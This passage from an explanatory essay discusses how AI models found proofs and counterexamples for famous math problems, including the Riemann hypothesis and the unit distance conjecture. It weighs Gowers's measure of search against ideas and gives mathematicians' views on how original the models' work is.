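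These figures cover the proof and the attempts to explain it, but not the search for it. A labeller who read all 17 million lines would find no failed steps, because Lean accepts only steps that work. Maksym Radziwill, a mathematician quoted by Quanta Magazine, objected that the four-page paper contained nonsensical statements and that the proof did not explain why the hypothesis is true.

At least one earlier attempt by a Claude model had failed. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and found a weaker result instead. According to TechSpot, Claude showed that at least 67.2 per cent of the relevant zeros lie where all of them would be if the hypothesis were true, up from 41.6 per cent. Someone who read only the paper on this result might assume it had been the goal from the start.

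### How much search can an idea replace?

In the comments published by Alon and colleagues, the mathematician Timothy Gowers suggests a way to compare ideas with search, which is to measure a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the hints take k bits to write down, an expert without them could try all 2^k possible sets. Ten bits give 1,024 possibilities, and 20 bits give more than a million. A route that a model finds once in 1,000 attempts therefore corresponds to about ten bits of hints.

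For the unit distance problem, the first hint might be to look for a counterexample, and the second might be to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, which was to try number fields of increasing degree (roughly, size) while keeping certain other quantities bounded. Gowers argues that the first hint should count for more than the one bit needed to choose between a proof and a counterexample, because most mathematicians thought the conjecture was true. If they would look for a counterexample only one time in 16, the hint would be worth four bits.

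Gowers guesses that this proof needs a fairly short set of hints. He was relieved that the model had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer trying many constructions and getting lucky without deep insight, though he doesn't claim this is what happened.

Gowers (2026) developed the point in August in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, after OpenAI announced solutions to ten more major problems. He notes that almost all of the most famous problems models had solved were solved by finding counterexamples, though models could also prove difficult theorems. He also warns that what counts as a counterexample is less clear than it looks. For example, Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. This can be restated as finding a single number beyond which there are no exceptions, but nobody would call the theorem a counterexample.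 The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later doesn't fit the pattern of solving famous problems by counterexample.

Even finding a counterexample may require more than going through cases. Another counterexample on Gowers's list disproves the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a certain kind of polynomial map always has a polynomial inverse. In *Brute intelligence*, benn quotes Tao's view that this counterexample was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force". There are so many possible formulas that a blind search would almost certainly miss it. But a model could still search over ideas instead of individual cases, by trying many promising families of formulas.

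The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who later joined OpenAI, puts more weight on persistence. When he looked for a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture himself, he thought of using number fields of increasing degree, but found the idea intimidating because such calculations take a long time and often fail. He thinks models may have an advantage because they can keep working on difficult problems without getting overwhelmed. If he is right, coming up with the idea was easier than following it far enough to see that it worked.

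Sawin explains why people had so little encouragement to continue. The most natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger number field and use more and more of its points, but this gives essentially the same number of pairs as the original grid, whichever field one chooses. A solver who relied on hill-climbing would see no improvement from changing the field and have little reason to try a sequence of fields.

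Shankar thinks the result shows that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out. Bubeck is more modest about this proof. In an interview quoted in Hulick's *How AI solved an open math problem*, he says that it isn't quite a spark of genius and that the model combined existing tools very well. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, says in the same article that AI is most useful for exploring "a thousand dead ends" to find an occasional connection that people have missed.

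These views are compatible. Nobody had successfully applied these tools to the problem before, so the proof's idea is original in content, even if the model found it after hundreds of failures. The number of failures remains unclear. Gowers saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored possible hints much less efficiently than people do, but he was judging from the edited version. The unedited trace could show how many approaches the model tried in the successful run. Estimating how often the model finds the idea would also require the failed runs.
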